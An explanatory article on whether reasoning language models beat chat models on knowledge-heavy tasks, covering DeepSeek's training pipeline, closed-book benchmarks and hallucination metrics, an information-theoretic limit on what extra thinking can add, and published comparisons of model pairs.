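# Do reasoning models beat chat models when a task needs knowledge more than long thought?

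## What is being compared, and on which tasks

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since 2024, developers have offered two main kinds. A chat model, which papers often call an instruct model, answers a request directly. A reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, called its reasoning trace, before it answers. Reasoning models are far better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether they are also better at tasks that mostly require knowledge, such as naming the winner of an obscure prize. They disagree partly because their experiments measure different things.

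### One base model, several products

Every model discussed here starts as a base model, which developers create through pretraining. They take a network with random weights, run a huge body of text through it, and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next token better. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining. Researchers call those facts parametric knowledge because they are in the network's parameters (its weights), not in a document that the model can consult. A base model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

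The Chinese company DeepSeek has documented the next steps unusually well, and it built two of its models from the same base. Newer models have long since overtaken both. The base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of mostly Chinese and English text. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek turned it into the chat model DeepSeek-V3 by first fine-tuning it on 1.5 million examples of requests with good responses. The company then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several responses to a prompt, a fixed rule or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

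The reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, started from the same base model but went through a longer training process. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experiment, R1-Zero, that used no example answers. The engineers gave the base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, sampled 16 attempts at each, and rewarded an attempt if its final answer was right and its reasoning was inside the designated tags. They did not grade the reasoning itself. This general method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

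This method scores each attempt relative to its group by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing about the answer. So on factual questions, this kind of training cannot reinforce a name that never appears in any attempt. On the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its traces grew steadily longer.

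Those traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1 itself, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base on thousands of readable examples, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and then collected good outputs. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that the next round of fine-tuning started from the untouched V3 base, using about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. A last round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general helpfulness. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B follow much the same recipe.

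The comparison between V3 and R1 is not entirely clean, because their training overlapped. V3's training examples in mathematics, code and logic came from an internal version of R1, and R1 reused some of V3's non-reasoning examples. When DeepSeek trained an older chat model on R1-derived data, the model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 74.6% to 83.2%. V3 is therefore a chat model that has already had some reasoning training indirectly, and a small gap between it and R1 could partly reflect that.

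Hybrid models allow a tighter comparison because the same weights can answer with or without reasoning. To make one, Alibaba's Qwen team took a model already trained to reason and fine-tuned it on examples with and without reasoning traces (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). The software switches reasoning off by putting an empty reasoning block at the start of the response, so the model goes straight to its answer (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). A user can also cap the number of thinking tokens. When the model reaches the cap, the software inserts a sentence telling it to answer now. The smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes by imitating the larger ones, a method called distillation.

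Hybrids let researchers turn reasoning on or off while parametric knowledge stays fixed, which is why *Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses them. But a hybrid with its reasoning off may be a poor example of a chat model. On the business tasks in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), the largest original Qwen3 model, with thinking off, barely beat a much smaller model from the previous generation. In July 2025 the Qwen team replaced the hybrids with separate instruct and thinking versions, and the new instruct version of that model took first place. Comparing a hybrid's two modes may therefore slightly overstate the benefit of reasoning.

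### Knowing and working out

A task is limited by knowledge when the model fails because it lacks a fact, and by deliberation when the model has all the facts it needs but must still combine them correctly.

For example, a model asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 can't infer the answer, Michio Sugeno, from the question, however long it reasons. Reasoning can even produce a plausible wrong answer. In a grading example DeepSeek published, the response names Jürgen Schmidhuber and justifies the choice with a fluent account of his work on neural networks.

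Now take an AIME problem from the same paper. Call a whole number n "b-eautiful" if it has exactly two digits in base b and those digits add up to √n. Find the smallest b for which more than ten such numbers exist. Everything required is in the question or in school algebra:

1. Write the digits as x and y and their sum as s. Then xb + y = s², and putting s − x in place of y gives s(s − 1) = x(b − 1). So b − 1 must divide s(s − 1).
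2. Since s and s − 1 share no factors, each prime power in b − 1 has to divide one or the other entirely. That is two choices for every distinct prime.
3. With m distinct primes there are 2ᵐ solutions, less one in which the first digit would be zero. More than ten solutions therefore takes four primes.
4. The smallest number with four distinct primes is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, so b is 211.

A model that must produce "211" as its first token is unlikely to be right, but one that writes out the steps can work towards the answer and check itself along the way. The scores are consistent with this. R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems and V3 solved 39.2%, while the gap was much smaller on SimpleQA, the test that contains the award question, where R1 got 30.1% and V3 got 24.9%.

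Many tasks need both knowledge and reasoning. To work out whether Verdi was older at the premiere of *Aida* than Gustave Eiffel was when his tower opened, a model must recall four dates, do two subtractions and compare the results (Verdi was 58, Eiffel 56). FRAMES is a benchmark of questions that chain facts together in this way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) uses it without documents, to test memory and multi-step reasoning, while DeepSeek uses it to measure how well a model works with long documents. A gain on FRAMES can therefore come from better recall, chaining or reading, and readers can't tell which from the benchmark's name alone.

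One way to test whether knowledge or reasoning limits a model's performance is to supply the missing information and see whether the score rises sharply. *Knowledge before Reasoning* (2026) reports such an experiment on assigning enzymes their standard classification codes. Five reasoning models, including gpt-5.5 and gemini-3.1-pro, were tested on 1,349 items. Without reference material, their accuracy fell sharply under every method. With it, they did far better and their scores were mostly close, so access to information mattered more than the choice of method or model.

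### What a closed-book test measures

A closed-book test gives the model a question without search or documents. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) gives the usual rationale, which is that any correct answer must then reflect knowledge in the weights. This is nearly right, though some correct answers are lucky guesses. A wrong answer may mean either that the fact never got into the weights or that it is there and the model failed to produce it, which is a recall failure. Much of the case for reasoning on factual questions depends on how common recall failures are.

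SimpleQA is the most common closed-book test in this literature. OpenAI released it in October 2024 with 4,326 short questions, and Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how they chose them in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Each question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time, and a second person answering independently had to give the same answer. At least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, also had to be wrong. Because of that last rule, a low SimpleQA score does not show how well a model answers ordinary questions, and differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty. Some later studies use SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of 1,000 questions.

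A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Hedging earns no credit, so if the right answer is the footballer Wout Weghorst, a response that names him but adds that van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect.

### Scoring ten questions

Suppose two models sit the same ten closed-book questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 7 |
| Wrong | 3 | 2 |
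| Declined to answer | 3 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 70% |
| Hallucination ratio | 30% | 20% |
| Abstention | 30% | 10% |
| "Hallucination rate" on some leaderboards | 3 of 6, or 50% | 2 of 3, or 67% |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination ratio, as Zhao and colleagues define it, is the share of all questions that it answers incorrectly, and abstentions make up the rest. A model with higher accuracy can also give more wrong answers. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, GPT-4o was right on 38.2% of questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 28.9%, but GPT-4o was also wrong more often (60.8% against 36.1%) because it declined only 1% of the questions. Abstention also depends heavily on the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues told models to answer only if sure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions, and they had to drop the instruction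 for those two models.

The last row of the table is easy to misread. Some leaderboards compute a "hallucination rate" only over the questions that a model did not get right, and on that measure Model B looks worse than Model A even though it gave fewer wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses this version, dividing wrong answers by the total of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. It reports 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model reasons. The 81% applies only to the 61% of questions that GPT-5 did not get right, so its wrong answers come to about 49% of the whole test. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all questions, so figures from the two kinds of source are not comparable.

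The remaining measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If Model A tries each of the ten questions five times, and is right at least once on the four it got right before and on three others, its pass@5 on this set is 70%. For a single question with a chance p of success on each independent try, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that answers correctly one time in five has a pass@5 of about 67%. Pass@k is useful for measuring whether a model can produce the correct answer at all, as opposed to what it usually says. It is a poor guide to everyday usefulness, since a user who sees five different answers does not know which to believe, and repeated guessing raises the score on questions with few plausible answers.

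### Where the question came from

Before reasoning models, people prompted models for a chain of thought with phrases such as "think step by step". In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied where this helped. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 with a total of 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompts and direct answers. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

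Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, chain of thought made almost no difference unless an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. As much as 95% of the total gain came from those items. When they separated planning a solution from carrying it out, most of the benefit came from carrying it out. That step involves calculating and keeping track of intermediate results, which a model doesn't need to do to recall an award winner.

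This study is limited evidence about reasoning models because it tested prompting, on models that mostly predate them. The paper itself suggested heavier training for chains of thought as a way forward. Its "encyclopedic knowledge" category consisted mostly of open-book tasks, so it barely tested recall from memory. The pattern may also differ for reasoning models. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt of four reasoning models helped slightly on closed-book questions (by 1.1% and 1.3% on two question sets for gpt-oss-20b) but did not help on mathematics, where RLVR had presumably already taught them to reason well.

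The usual argument for expecting little from reasoning on factual tasks is that a reasoning model and a chat model from the same base inherit the same facts, associations and biases from pretraining. Training for reasoning adds few new facts and mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows over many steps. So when the answer depends on a stored fact, the two models should score about the same and get the same questions wrong.

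Zhao and colleagues express part of this argument as a mathematical upper limit on what extra thinking can add to a fixed model. Experiments test the argument in different ways. Some compare released models, which differ in much besides reasoning. Others switch reasoning on and off in the same model or vary how long a model thinks. Still others edit the reasoning traces, change the training, or check whether reasoning and chat models fail on the same questions.

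## The theoretical limit on what thinking can add

Zhao and colleagues proved that however long a fixed model thinks, its output cannot contain more information about the right answer than its weights already do. The theorem is sound but narrower than it first appears, and we can't use it to compare reasoning models with chat models without a further premise.

### Facts with no pattern behind them

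The theorem is about arbitrary facts, an idea that Zhao and colleagues took from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. No pattern links names to birthdays, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help the model work out his.

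Formally, an arbitrary-fact question has m candidate answers, each equally likely to be right. The answers to different questions are independent, so learning one doesn't help a model predict another. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contrasts such facts with systematic ones like arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rule can answer questions it has never seen.

Some failures that look like missing facts have another cause. V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials, while R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly got 1. Kalai and colleagues point out that models read text in chunks, here D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count without spelling the word out. V3 could presumably spell the word but didn't use the spelling to count.

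Models can learn arbitrary facts that appear often in training text. They seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, for example, even though birthdays follow no pattern. Rare facts are harder to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues' theory implies that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Thinking is hopeless only when a fact can't be inferred and isn't stored in the weights.

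### From the answer to the output

Zhao and colleagues treat thinking as a loop. A procedure sends the model some text, receives a sampled response, and uses everything so far to choose the next text, until its budget runs out. It then computes a final answer from the transcript. Both a long chain of thought and a majority vote over fifteen sampled answers fit this description. The procedure can read the model's token probabilities, but it cannot change the weights or use anything outside the model.

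The argument follows the truth through this loop:

1. The right answer affects the training text, which affects the weights. If someone else had won the award, the weights would be slightly different.
2. The weights produce the transcript. The truth has no other way in, because each query depends only on the question and earlier text, and each response depends only on the weights and the query.
3. The procedure computes the output from the transcript.

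Write A for the right answer, W for the weights, T for the transcript and R for the output. The chain is then A → W → T → R. The mutual information I(A; X) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about A. With 1,024 equally likely answers the initial uncertainty is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and one bit is enough to rule out half of them. The data-processing inequality is a standard result that information can't grow along a chain like this:

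I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; W)

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, states, "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data."

These quantities are averages over the possible answers, so the theorem limits accuracy across a class of questions but doesn't rule out a lucky guess on a single question.

### Turning bits into an error rate

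Fano's inequality converts the information limit into a minimum error rate. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it through the uncertainty that remains once the output is known. One part is whether the output is right. The other arises only if it is wrong, and is which of the m − 1 other candidates is the true answer. With P for the probability of error and equally likely candidates, this gives:

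log₂ m − I ≤ h(P) + P log₂(m − 1)

Here h(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) is the uncertainty about whether the output is right, which is never more than 1 bit. Replacing h(P) with 1 and m − 1 with m gives the simpler bound that Zhao and colleagues use, with I now standing for the information in the weights:

P ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

If a question has 1,024 equally likely answers and the model's weights hold 1 bit of information about the right one, the error rate is at least 1 − (1 + 1)/10 = 80%. With 7 bits, it is at least 1 − (7 + 1)/10 = 20%.

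The simple bound is loose when the information is zero. It gives a minimum error of 90%, whereas a model guessing with no information about the answer is wrong 1,023 times in 1,024, or 99.9% of the time. The bound allows a full bit for the uncertainty about whether the output is right, but that uncertainty is only about 0.01 bits when the output is almost always wrong. The unsimplified inequality gives the correct 99.9%.

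Even the sharper bound is a best case, because the same number of bits can be more or less useful. With seven bits per question, a model could know 70% of the answers and nothing about the rest. It could also be able to narrow every question only to eight candidates, which would leave it wrong seven times in eight.

| Information in the weights | Simple bound | Sharper bound | Error if some answers are known outright | Error if every question has a shortlist |
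|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 90% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 bit | 80% | 84% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 7 bits | 20% | 22% | 30% | 87.5% |

So a model can be far below the theorem's ceiling and still have nothing to gain from thinking. Zhao and colleagues don't estimate how many bits a model holds about the answers to SimpleQA, so the theorem doesn't give a numerical limit on scores there.

Because the bound counts abstentions as errors, the minimum hallucination rate it implies depends on how many questions a model attempts. With 1 bit and 1,024 candidates, accuracy can't exceed 20%, so a model that answers half the questions must give wrong answers to at least 30% of all questions, and one that answers 90% must give wrong answers to at least 70%. If longer thinking makes a model attempt more questions without improving its accuracy, each extra attempt adds a wrong answer, but only experiments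 can settle whether it makes a model attempt more.

The simple bound is useless for yes-or-no questions, as Scarlett and Cevher warn, because with two candidates it reduces to P ≥ −I, which is always true. The sharper bound becomes h(P) ≥ 1 − I. With no information the error rate is 50%, but with half a bit it can be as low as 11%. Checking a claim can therefore take much less stored knowledge than producing the answer.

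### Missing information and unused information

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two regimes. More thinking can improve the answer in the compute-limited regime, where the model has enough information but doesn't fully use it. In the information-limited regime, the model has too little information for thinking to make much difference.

Questions that chain facts together, like the one about Verdi and Eiffel, can involve both regimes. Extra steps help a model combine the dates it has stored but can't supply a date it never learned.

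To illustrate the regimes, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini difficult research questions from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without one, accuracy stayed the same even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens. This is good evidence that access to information matters, but weaker evidence about closed-book questions, because a model that searches for longer also finds more documents, which could explain the gain.

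Without a separate measure of what the weights hold, the reasoning can also become circular, with a task called compute-limited if thinking helped and information-limited if it didn't. When thinking failed to improve two small Qwen3 models on SimpleQA, Zhao and colleagues suggested that the models might lack the information. But recall failures that thinking didn't fix would produce the same scores. Distinguishing the two requires an independent test of storage, such as checking whether the model can reproduce the fact in a context like the one it was trained on.

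### Why a quick answer can fall short of the ceiling

The limit depends on what the model's weights hold, and its first answer may use only part of that. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a comparable example, an intercepted message in code. In the standard sense of information theory, the message contains as much about the enemy's plans as the decoded text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it, but it is worthless to a reader who can't.

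Their alternative measure counts only the information that a limited reader can use. They fix a set of prediction methods V and ask how much better the best of them can predict Y when it is given X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Each H_V is the lowest average prediction loss that any method in the set can achieve. By this measure, decoding a message creates usable information. The data-processing inequality still holds for ordinary mutual information, which measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could extract.

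A model that must answer immediately is like the reader who can't decode. Thinking gives it more computation, and a reasoning trace may bring up something that makes the stored fact easier to reach. This seems to happen, and it doesn't conflict with the theorem. *Thinking to Recall* reports that reasoning lets models give correct answers that are otherwise effectively unreachable, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that models encode but can't state directly.

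Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, arguing that theories of information should account for what a program learns through computation. The game-playing program AlphaZero clearly learned a lot, since it reached superhuman strength from the rules and self-play alone. Yet classical information theory implies that it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training algorithm are short and simple to describe.

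This is a fair objection to the view that computation can never produce anything new, but it doesn't show that computation can produce arbitrary facts. The rules of chess determine which moves are good, even if finding them takes an enormous amount of computation, whereas a stranger's birthday can't be derived from anything else a model has learned. Finzi and colleagues use randomly generated keys in a configuration file as an example of data with almost no structure to learn, and an arbitrary fact is much more like one of those keys than like a chess position.

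The bigger difficulty is that the answers to real questions are often related to other facts. Suppose no text states a scientist's birthday, but a profile mentions that she was born on the day of the first Moon landing. The date follows from two facts that the model may well have. More often the clues only narrow down the answer. For example, knowing what field an award honours rules out nearly everyone as its winner. The data-processing inequality still holds, but we can't conclude that the weights hold no information about a fact just because the training text never stated it. That conclusion relies on the answers being independent.

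Zhao and colleagues discuss a related relaxation that lets some candidates be more likely than others. The initial uncertainty is then the entropy H of the possible answers instead of log₂ m, and the bound becomes P ≥ (H − I − 1)/log₂ m. If one of 1,024 candidates has a 90% chance of being right and the others share the rest equally, H is about 1.5 bits, and the minimum error at I = 0 falls to about 5%. A model that stores nothing about the particular case can be wrong only 10% of the time by always naming the most likely candidate.

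### More thinking is not the same as a different model

The theorem compares a model with itself, given more or less time to think. A reasoning model and a chat model have different weights, so each has its own ceiling, and the theorem doesn't establish how the two ceilings are related. To conclude that the models should score about the same on factual questions, we have to assume that post-training (everything after pretraining) added few facts to either, and that both use a similar share of what they know. The second assumption is doubtful, because training for reasoning might teach a model to use more of its existing knowledge.

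We can partly derive the first assumption. Suppose developers turn a base model into a reasoning model by training it only on mathematics problems whose answers are unrelated to who won an award. Then the winner, the base model and the reasoning model form another chain, and by the same inequality the reasoning model can't hold more information about the winner than the base model did. It could hold less if training degraded some of the stored information.

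The derivation no longer holds once post-training includes material about the facts in question. A fine-tuning example can state the answer, and a reward can also carry information because the grader has the answer key. DeepSeek fine-tuned both V3 and R1 on many examples outside mathematics and code, so neither model strictly meets the condition.

Still, rewards carry very little information compared with text. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates about one bit per attempt. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. That makes 5.3 million attempts, and so about 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but adjusted only 13 numbers,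 or 26 bytes in all. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, enough to record the answers to about 20 questions with 1,024 options each, so a large stock of new facts can't explain the gain.

Reinforcement learning could still, in principle, teach a model the answers to a factual test. At 10 bits each, all 4,326 SimpleQA answers would take about 43,000 bits, which is under 1% of R1-Zero's total. But R1-Zero was rewarded for mathematics, coding and logic, and that matters more than the number of rewards.

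A small amount of information can also affect performance greatly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that most of the information a model gets from pretraining helps it predict words irrelevant to any given task, while each reward in reinforcement learning bears directly on success. If a model stores an award winner's name but rarely produces it, a small adjustment might make that name its usual answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) attributes improved recall after reinforcement learning to this kind of shift, not to new knowledge.

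Adding a missing fact through rewards is much harder, because the model first has to produce the right answer by chance. Sixteen random guesses among 1,024 candidates include the right one only 1.6% of the time. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, improving much on a base model can take exponentially many graded attempts, though it says it is unclear to what extent reinforcement learning can create new knowledge in practice.

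### What the argument predicts

The theorem and the added premises make different predictions, so a result can count against one without touching the other.

- When researchers compare released models, the theorem predicts nothing, because the weights differ. The added premises predict a small gap on factual questions between models from the same base. A large one would mean that post-training had added facts or improved recall, or that the models differ in some other way.
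- Switching reasoning on in a hybrid leaves the ceiling where it was. Accuracy can still rise if the model was failing to recall or combine facts it had stored. A big gain would refute the idea that direct answers already use everything in the weights, and would leave the theorem intact.
- With longer thinking, accuracy should eventually level off. The theorem doesn't say how soon, or whether the plateau will be anywhere near the ceiling.
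- If researchers edit a reasoning trace by adding a true fact, they have brought in outside information and the limit no longer applies. It does apply if the added text came from the model itself.
- Training on mathematics shouldn't teach a model new arbitrary facts. If training on some factual questions improves answers to unrelated ones, the cause must be better use of stored knowledge.
- In checking tasks, a fraction of a bit can be enough for high accuracy, so a chat model may do well without thinking. Reasoning should help most when a claim combines several facts.
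- Two models that lack the same fact should both fail on it, but they needn't give the same wrong answer. If they guessed independently among 1,023 wrong candidates, they would agree about 0.1% of the time. Much more agreement than that would point to shared associations from pretraining, which the theorem does not address.

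## Released reasoning and chat models compared on factual questions

In direct comparisons on factual questions, released reasoning models usually score higher than chat models, but the size of their lead depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 beats DeepSeek-V3 by about 2 points on general trivia and by 24 points on medical codes. Some reasoning models score lower than the models their developers started from.

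### Eight pairs on three tests

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compares eight chat models with their reasoning counterparts. Four pairs come from Alibaba's Qwen family, two from DeepSeek, and two from Moonshot AI's Kimi family.

The models took three closed-book tests. PopQA has questions about mostly obscure people, places and works, such as the capital of Poni Province in Burkina Faso (Gaoua), and the model writes its own answer. The other two tests are multiple choice and cover the meanings of codes, one from the International Patent Classification and the other from several medical coding systems. Each model answered every question three times, and its most frequent answer counted.

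The table shows the reasoning model's lead in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies. The "direct" prompt asked for only the final answer. The "structured" prompt told the model to recall relevant information step by step before answering.

| Pair | PopQA, direct | PopQA, structured | Patent codes, direct | Patent codes, structured | Medical codes, direct | Medical codes, structured |
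|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.4 | 6.5 | 5.0 | −4.0 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.7 | 1.0 | 11.7 | 2.1 | 10.0 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.5 | 2.6 | 8.5 | −2.2 | 9.9 | −5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 22.3 | 2.1 | 23.7 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −2.1 | 26.8 | −1.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 23.9 | 8.0 |
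| Kimi-K2.5 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 20.6 | 3.6 |
| Average | 6.7 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 16.4 | 2.1 |

With the direct prompt, the reasoning model scored higher in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Its average lead on PopQA was modest, roughly as the argument from shared knowledge predicts. Its average lead on medical codes was much too large for that argument to explain, at least in its simple form. The patent test has only 94 questions, so the sampling error on a single score is about 5 points, and most of the leads there could be noise.

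The direct prompt also favours reasoning models, because a chat model must answer at once while a reasoning model still writes a trace of up to 10,000 tokens first. A reasoning model's lead under this prompt therefore reflects both its different training and the reasoning it does before answering.

### Working through a code

The structured prompt gives the chat model some of that time. Its instructions for code questions are to recall the general category and structure of the code, assess each option, and then choose.

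One question asks what procedure code 57.95 means in ICD-9, an older edition of the International Classification of Diseases. The options are a procedure to relieve pressure in the eye, replacement of a urinary catheter, fusion of a joint, and a heart biopsy. V3 chose the eye procedure when asked directly. With the structured prompt, it stated that category 57 covers operations on the bladder, identified 57.95 as replacing a catheter, and rejected the other options because they concern other parts of the body. R1 reasoned in much the same way without being instructed to.

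In this example, a model can choose the right meaning for 57.95 using only the fact that 57 is about the bladder, because just one option involves the urinary system. So some of the improvement on medical codes may come from ruling out options with partial knowledge, which is easier than recalling the exact fact. This shortcut works less well on the patent test, where the wrong options come from neighbouring codes.

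On the medical test, the structured prompt raised V3's score from 54.1% to 71.7% and R1's only from 77.8% to 79.2%. That cut R1's lead from 23.7 points to 7.5. On PopQA, the two models tied at 56.9%.

The chat model scored higher in six of the 24 comparisons, but these results are weaker evidence than the count suggests. On medical codes, the structured prompt lowered the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B from 64.1% to 58.0%. The chat version scored 63.1%, which is above the reasoning version's lowered score but below its original one. If each model is given its best prompt, all three of the chat models' leads on medical codes disappear. Their three leads on patent codes remain, but each is a difference of only two to four questions.

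Zhang and colleagues conclude that the chat models already had the knowledge but lacked a good way to reach it. Their results for Kimi-K2.5 support the claim that the knowledge was already there. With the structured prompt, its chat version answered 78% of medical questions correctly on all three runs, up from 60%. Random guessing among four options would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting a question right all three times.

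There is less evidence that the models specifically needed to work through a hierarchy. A third prompt asked for an answer followed by an explanation, so only the structured prompt required the chat model to write anything useful before answering. On PopQA, the structured prompt doesn't mention a hierarchy. It instructs the model to identify the kind of fact in question, recall what is relevant and answer, yet it still raised V3's score from 43.0% to 56.9%. Any opportunity to think first might have helped as much. Testing that would require a prompt that let the chat model reason freely before answering.

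A further experiment with V3 and R1 varied how many steps a model had to recall. Each question named two patent codes and asked for the narrowest category containing both. For example, A47L 5/24 is directly under 5/22, while 5/30 is under 5/28, which is under 5/22. The answer is 5/22, and reaching it takes three steps in total. The researchers scored how well each model's path matched the true one, from 0 to 1. On two-step questions, V3 scored 0.865 and R1 scored 0.725. R1 led from four steps onwards and was 0.107 ahead at six.

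The test had only 20 questions at each depth. A larger version, with 100 questions per depth on a category system derived from Wikipedia, gave the same pattern with smaller differences. V3 led by 0.083 at two steps, and R1 led by 0.054 at six. These results fit the idea that reasoning helps when a model must recall several linked facts, and they suggest that a chat model may do at least as well when there are few steps.

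### Reasoning models that fell behind

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, got much less favourable results for many reasoning models. They tested the models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a set of 17,944 trivia questions, and removed TriviaQA's supporting passages so that the models had to answer from memory.

The study sorted twelve reasoning models by training recipe: fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning (as for R1), reinforcement learning alone (as for R1-Zero), or fine-tuning alone, usually by distillation. The table lists the accuracy of each starting or comparison model first, then the accuracy of the reasoning model.

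| Recipe | Comparison model → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
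| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-distilled version | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-distilled version | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-distilled version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-distilled version | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
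| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models with both training stages improved on both tests. Each of the other eight lost accuracy on at least one, and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost two thirds of its TriviaQA score.

Yao and colleagues attribute wrong answers to two faults in the reasoning traces. Sometimes a model repeats the same mistaken line of thought, in slightly different words, until it runs out of space. Sometimes its final answer contradicts its own reasoning, as when a distilled model concluded that Freddie Keppard founded a jazz band but answered "Fred Hager". The researchers used a second model to check wrong answers for both faults. On TriviaQA, it found repetition in 6% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's wrong answers, 15% of DeepMath-Zero's and 18% of a distilled Qwen model's. Zhang and colleagues found a similar fault in 80% of 40 wrong answers from a distilled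 model, which wrote phrases like "wait" as if reconsidering but kept its first guess.

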